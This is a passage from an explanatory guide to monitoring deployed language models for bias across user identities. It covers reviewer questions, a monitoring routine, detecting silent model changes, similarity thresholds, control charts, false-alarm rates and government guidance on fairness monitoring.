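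### Questions for the reviewer

Since the scores can't settle whether a flagged bundle contains a fault, a person has to read it. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. Is the identity relevant? The reviewer should decide this before reading the answers, and write down the fact, rule or need that ought to differ. For the jobs report, a student may need to know about entry-level hiring and a retired senior about interest on savings. If the reviewer can't name anything, the answers should be equivalent. "Either approach is acceptable" is also a legitimate verdict.

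2. Are the facts right? This includes the statements that all the answers share, because an error that every reader receives adds nothing to either score. It also includes claims about the group itself, such as who qualifies for a benefit.

3. Does the advice or its quality differ, or only the wording? The reviewer can list the recommendations, warnings and options in each answer, and then compare their depth and the competence they assume. Two answers with different examples may be equally good. An answer that explains interest rates to a student and tells a senior to ask a relative is not equally good, however kind it sounds.

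4. Who loses? One way to find out is to swap the answers and ask whether the senior would have been better off with the student's. The reviewer should also compare each answer with the one to the identity-free prompt, since a user can lose useful general advice when the model concentrates on their identity. If the answers are identical, the loser may be the person whose need they all ignore.

5. Did the user ask for tailoring? "I am a senior citizen. Tell me how this news article impacts me" invites an answer that takes age into account. A name in a stored profile does not. Even an explicit request has limits, because it gives the model a reason to discuss pensions but not to assume that the user is frail, lonely or bad with computers.

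## Using the scores to monitor a deployed model

An evaluator monitoring a deployed model can use semantic dispersion and sentiment disparity to choose response bundles for people to review. But the model, the news and the scoring software can all change between runs, so the evaluator also needs a way to tell which of them changed a score.

### A routine in seven steps

1. Send the same fixed set of counterfactual prompts in every run, and add prompts about fresh news.
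2. Collect several answers to each prompt, and include identity-free prompts and paraphrases.
3. Score every run with a frozen scorer, meaning the same version with the same settings and the same list of masked words.
4. Complete a reference period of about 20 runs before setting any limits, and have people read a sample of its bundles.
5. Write down the alarm rule before looking at new results.
6. Have people read the bundles that raise alarms, along with a random sample of those that don't.
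7. Record what the readers found and what caused it, together with the date, model version, prompts and scorer version.

The repeats and paraphrases separate an identity effect from chance and wording, and they also help to explain a rise in dispersion. If within-identity noise rises too, the model's answers have probably become more erratic for everyone.

Missing answers need to be counted separately for each identity. Haque and colleagues leave empty responses out of their averages and report how many scores remain. If a model stopped answering Muslim users, the average score for the remaining answers could stay the same or fall.

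### Did the model change, or the news?

Companies that host models can change them without telling anyone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the reply's most likely first tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

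Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents their test that needs only the model's output. It looks for prompts to which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change in the model can then make it pick the same one every time.

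Neither test shows whether a change affects how the model treats groups. But both take few resources to run, and the evaluator can use them to date the change and compare that date with any jump in the fairness scores. Ordinary error monitoring would often miss such a change. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that starts to ignore an instruction to list non-stop flights first. The software reports no error, and weeks pass before anyone identifies the problem.

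Fresh news changes the questions as well. Haque and colleagues' semantic figure was about 0.02 higher for topics such as immigration than for topics such as sports. If the first kind rose from 50% to 80% of the stories, the average would rise by about 0.006 even if the model stayed the same. Using the same mix of topics in every run reduces this effect, and the fixed prompts help to identify what remains:

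| Fixed prompts | Fresh prompts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Higher | The news, or behavior that appears only on new topics |
| Higher | Higher | A change in the model or its instructions, if the scorer is the same |
| Higher | Steady | Chance, or a change that affects only the fixed topics |

Fixed prompts can't replace fresh ones, because developers may tune a model to a test they know. The evaluator should therefore keep the fixed set private. The news stories in the set also become dated, and a newer model's training data may include their outcomes.

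A new version of the scorer can change every score at once. To check for this, the evaluator can store some answers from the reference period and score them again in every run. If their scores change, the scorer has changed. Before switching to a new scorer, the evaluator should rescore all the stored answers and calculate new limits.

A word's TF-IDF weight depends on the whole collection of texts. If the evaluator recalculates the weights every week, the distance between the same two answers can change each time. Freezing the weights solves this problem, but the software then ignores any word that was not in the original collection, such as the name of a new law.

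An organization may also change its own system prompt when it adopts a new model. *AI Assurance* recommends testing each change separately before testing them together. The evaluator can run the new model with the old prompt, then the old model with the new prompt, and finally the new model with the new prompt.

### One limit for every model

The simplest alarm rule uses the same limit for every model. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule in CAFFE, a framework structured like ordinary software tests. A tester sends a model two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and CAFFE measures how similar the answers are. If the similarity falls below a limit such as 0.9, the pair counts as a "fairness bug".

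Parziale and colleagues chose 0.9 because a higher limit detects more differences and because fairness researchers commonly accept deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equality. But the first reason would support a limit of 1 even more strongly, and how large a difference 0.1 represents depends heavily on the similarity measure. With DeBERTa embeddings, for example, many pairs of unrelated texts would score above 0.9.

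Three measures were tested on 10,858 pairs of answers from each of three models, and latent semantic analysis (LSA) was chosen. LSA compares texts using patterns of word co-occurrence. With LSA and a limit of 0.9, 75% of GPT-4o mini's pairs failed, as did 88.5% of Mistral 7B's and 93% of Llama 2 7B's. With the cosine between BERT embeddings, GPT-4o mini's failure rate was at most 6.3%.

LSA was chosen because it flagged the most pairs most consistently, but a measure that flagged every pair would have ranked first by that criterion. Nobody had labeled which pairs were really unfair, so we can't tell from these counts which measure is more accurate.

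The same problem affects Parziale and colleagues' comparison of CAFFE with METAL, an earlier testing framework. On toxicity detection, CAFFE failed 94% of Llama 2's pairs, compared with about 32% previously reported for METAL. They interpret the increase as better detection, but most of it could be false alarms.

The number of failures depends heavily on the limit. Parziale and colleagues also tried limits from 0.1 to 0.8 and found fewer failures than at 0.9. When GPT-4o mini answered questions, 71% of the pairs failed at 0.9. The median similarity was 0.825, so only half would have failed with the limit set there. At 0.7, the limit in their own worked example, about 23% would have failed if the similarities were normally distributed.

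Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results can't be used to estimate how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. If those answers varied as much as the answers in these pairs, 71% of pairs with no change of identity would also count as bugs.

Some of the prompts call for different answers. One pair asks how emotional sensitivity affects gay men's and straight men's lives, and a good answer about gay men might discuss stereotypes that don't apply to straight men. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that different answers can both be appropriate, and they leave the final judgment to the tester. A failed pair is therefore better described as something to review than as a bug.

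### Limits from the model's own past

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, compares each new score with the same model's earlier scores. If the reference period has a mean score x̄ and a standard deviation s, the usual limits are

$$\bar{x} \pm 3s$$

Suppose an evaluator runs the fixed prompts every week for 20 weeks, and the noise-corrected dispersion for one combination of dimension and prompt type averages 0.030, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The limits, set three standard deviations from the average, are 0.018 and 0.042. A score of 0.045 or 0.015 in week 21 would therefore raise an alarm. The lower limit is useful because an unusually low score may mean the model has started to refuse everyone in the same words.

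Limits calculated this way can differ greatly between models. Haque and colleagues' four news batches would give an upper limit of 0.051 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.196 for the more erratic Gemini 2.5 Flash. A score of 0.06 would raise an alarm for Claude but be below average for Gemini. Four batches are too few to set real limits, since a standard deviation estimated from four values is typically off by about 40%, compared with about 16% for 20 values.

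An erratic model's control chart has wide limits, so even a large change may not raise an alarm. If the model treated seniors badly throughout the reference period, that treatment becomes part of the baseline. Because the chart detects change rather than unfairness, people need to read some of the reference bundles first.

The three-standard-deviation rule is also slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the score in the example rises from 0.030 to 0.034 and stays there, the chart will take 44 weeks on average to raise an alarm, assuming normally distributed scores. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses:

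$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - \bar{x} - k)$$

Here x_t is the score in week t, and k is an allowance for chance variation, often half a standard deviation. With k = 0.002 and an alarm when C exceeds 0.016, the same rise takes about 8 weeks to detect, but false alarms become somewhat more frequent.

Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM as a possible improvement to their 2025 monitor, which reported a change only when the test statistic exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They needed such a strict rule because they ran about 375,000 hourly checks over a combined 43 years of endpoint monitoring. A limit of three standard deviations would have produced about 500 false alarms, even with normally distributed statistics.

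Comparing scores with a moving average works for detecting sudden changes. For fairness, a fixed reference period is safer, because a moving average would shift along with a slow deterioration and hide it.

### How many alarms are real

A fairness monitor also runs many tests. In Haque and colleagues' design, each news item gives 84 scores per model, one for content and one for tone in each of 42 bundles. With 23 models, that makes 1,932 scores per item.

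Nobody knows how many of these hide a real fault, so the following rates are assumptions. Suppose 2% of the scores come from bundles with a real fault, the alarm rule catches 70% of those, and 5% of the rest raise an alarm anyway:

| | Scores | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 39 | 27 |
| No fault | 1,893 | 95 |
| Total | 1,932 | 122 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.70}{0.02 \times 0.70 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = 0.22$$

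About four alarms in five are therefore false, although the rule wrongly flags only one faultless score in 20. The share depends strongly on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 122 | 22% |
| Faults behind 0.5% of scores | 103 | 7% |
| Faults behind 10% of scores | 222 | 61% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 46 | 59% |
| False-alarm rate of 1%, but only half of faults caught | 38 | 51% |

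Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a lot, even if the stricter rule misses more faults. The workload also matters, because a bundle contains seven answers on average, and 122 alarms from different bundles would mean reading about 850 answers for a single news item. At a minute per answer, that would take about 14 hours.

Before anyone reads the flagged bundles, the evaluator can collect new answers for them and drop the bundles whose scores return to normal. This removes many alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by the scorer, because a sentiment model that reacts to the word "poor" will react to it again.

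The rule also misses about 12 faults among the 1,810 scores that raised no alarm. A reader picking from these at random would find one fault in about 156 scores. A small sample from a single run will therefore usually contain no faults, but samples from many runs can be pooled. If readers check 300 randomly chosen bundles and find no faults, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%.

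The evaluator can gradually replace the assumptions with recorded outcomes. After a few months, the evaluator will know what share of alarms the readers confirmed and which dimensions or prompt types produced mostly false ones. The evaluator can then make alarms harder to trigger for those dimensions and prompt types.

### What official guidance asks for

The UK Government Digital Service recommends much of this routine in its guidance on bias in language models, which is part of its *AI Insights* series for public sector organizations and was updated in March 2026. The guidance recommends sampling live traffic and using control charts, with alerts when a metric is outside its expected range for a sustained period. Organizations should investigate minor breaches and act immediately on major ones. Incident records should include the metrics that triggered the alert, the response, the cause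 and the steps taken to prevent a recurrence.

The guidance gives no numerical limits. Organizations have to set their own and document the reasons, the trade-offs and who approved them. The guidance also doesn't mention semantic dispersion or sentiment disparity. Its metrics include a "Bias Score", which compares male-associated and female-associated terms in a model's output, and measures of whether outcomes and error rates are equal across groups. It requires counterfactual tests for high-risk uses but doesn't specify how to compare long answers.

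In the Government Digital Service's scheme, a public-facing chatbot starts at "high" risk, and any of several triggers raises it to "critical". Open-ended output is one of these triggers, so almost every public chatbot would be critical and would need real-time monitoring, panels of human evaluators, a monthly external audit and automatic rollback to the last model version known to be fair.

Automatic rollback is a poor response to an alarm from these two scores. If only 22% of alarms are real, most rollbacks would remove a version with no fault. An organization that uses a hosted model may also have no earlier version to return to. Rollback makes more sense after a person has confirmed a fault, or when the signal is unambiguous, such as when the model suddenly stops answering one group.

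Another UK government page, *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services*, says that public services must make sure users "are protected from bias", but it doesn't set out a test.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in their measurements, and another that it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. The report catalogs problems and doesn't set rules, but it notes that a White House budget office memo, M-25-21, contains continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies.

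### Claims and the evidence they need

Haque and colleagues consider it valid to claim that a model's answers varied more or less in one monitoring period, with the stated prompts and news. They reject claims that a model is globally fair, globally biased or permanently better than another. Many claims that an evaluator might want to make fall between these two:

| Claim | Is the score enough? | Evidence needed |
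|---|---|---|
| The scores for these prompts were higher than in the reference period. | Yes | The same prompts and a frozen scorer |
| People should read this bundle before the others. | Yes | Limits set separately for each identity list and prompt type |
| Identity changed the answers more than chance or rewording did. | No | Repeated answers, a paraphrase baseline and several prompt templates |
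| The model changed. | No | A lasting rise on the fixed prompts, unchanged scores for stored answers, and preferably a separate change test |
| Seniors get worse advice than students. | No | Human review of many answers, with the relevant differences written down beforehand |
| Everyone gets good advice, because the scores are low. | No | Fact checks of what the answers share, and a check for needs that all of them ignore |
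| One model is fairer than another for a particular use. | No | The same prompts and instructions for both models, answers of similar length, and human counts of confirmed faults |
| The model is fair to everyone. | No | No test can establish this; a random sample can only limit how common a specific fault is for the groups and uses tested |
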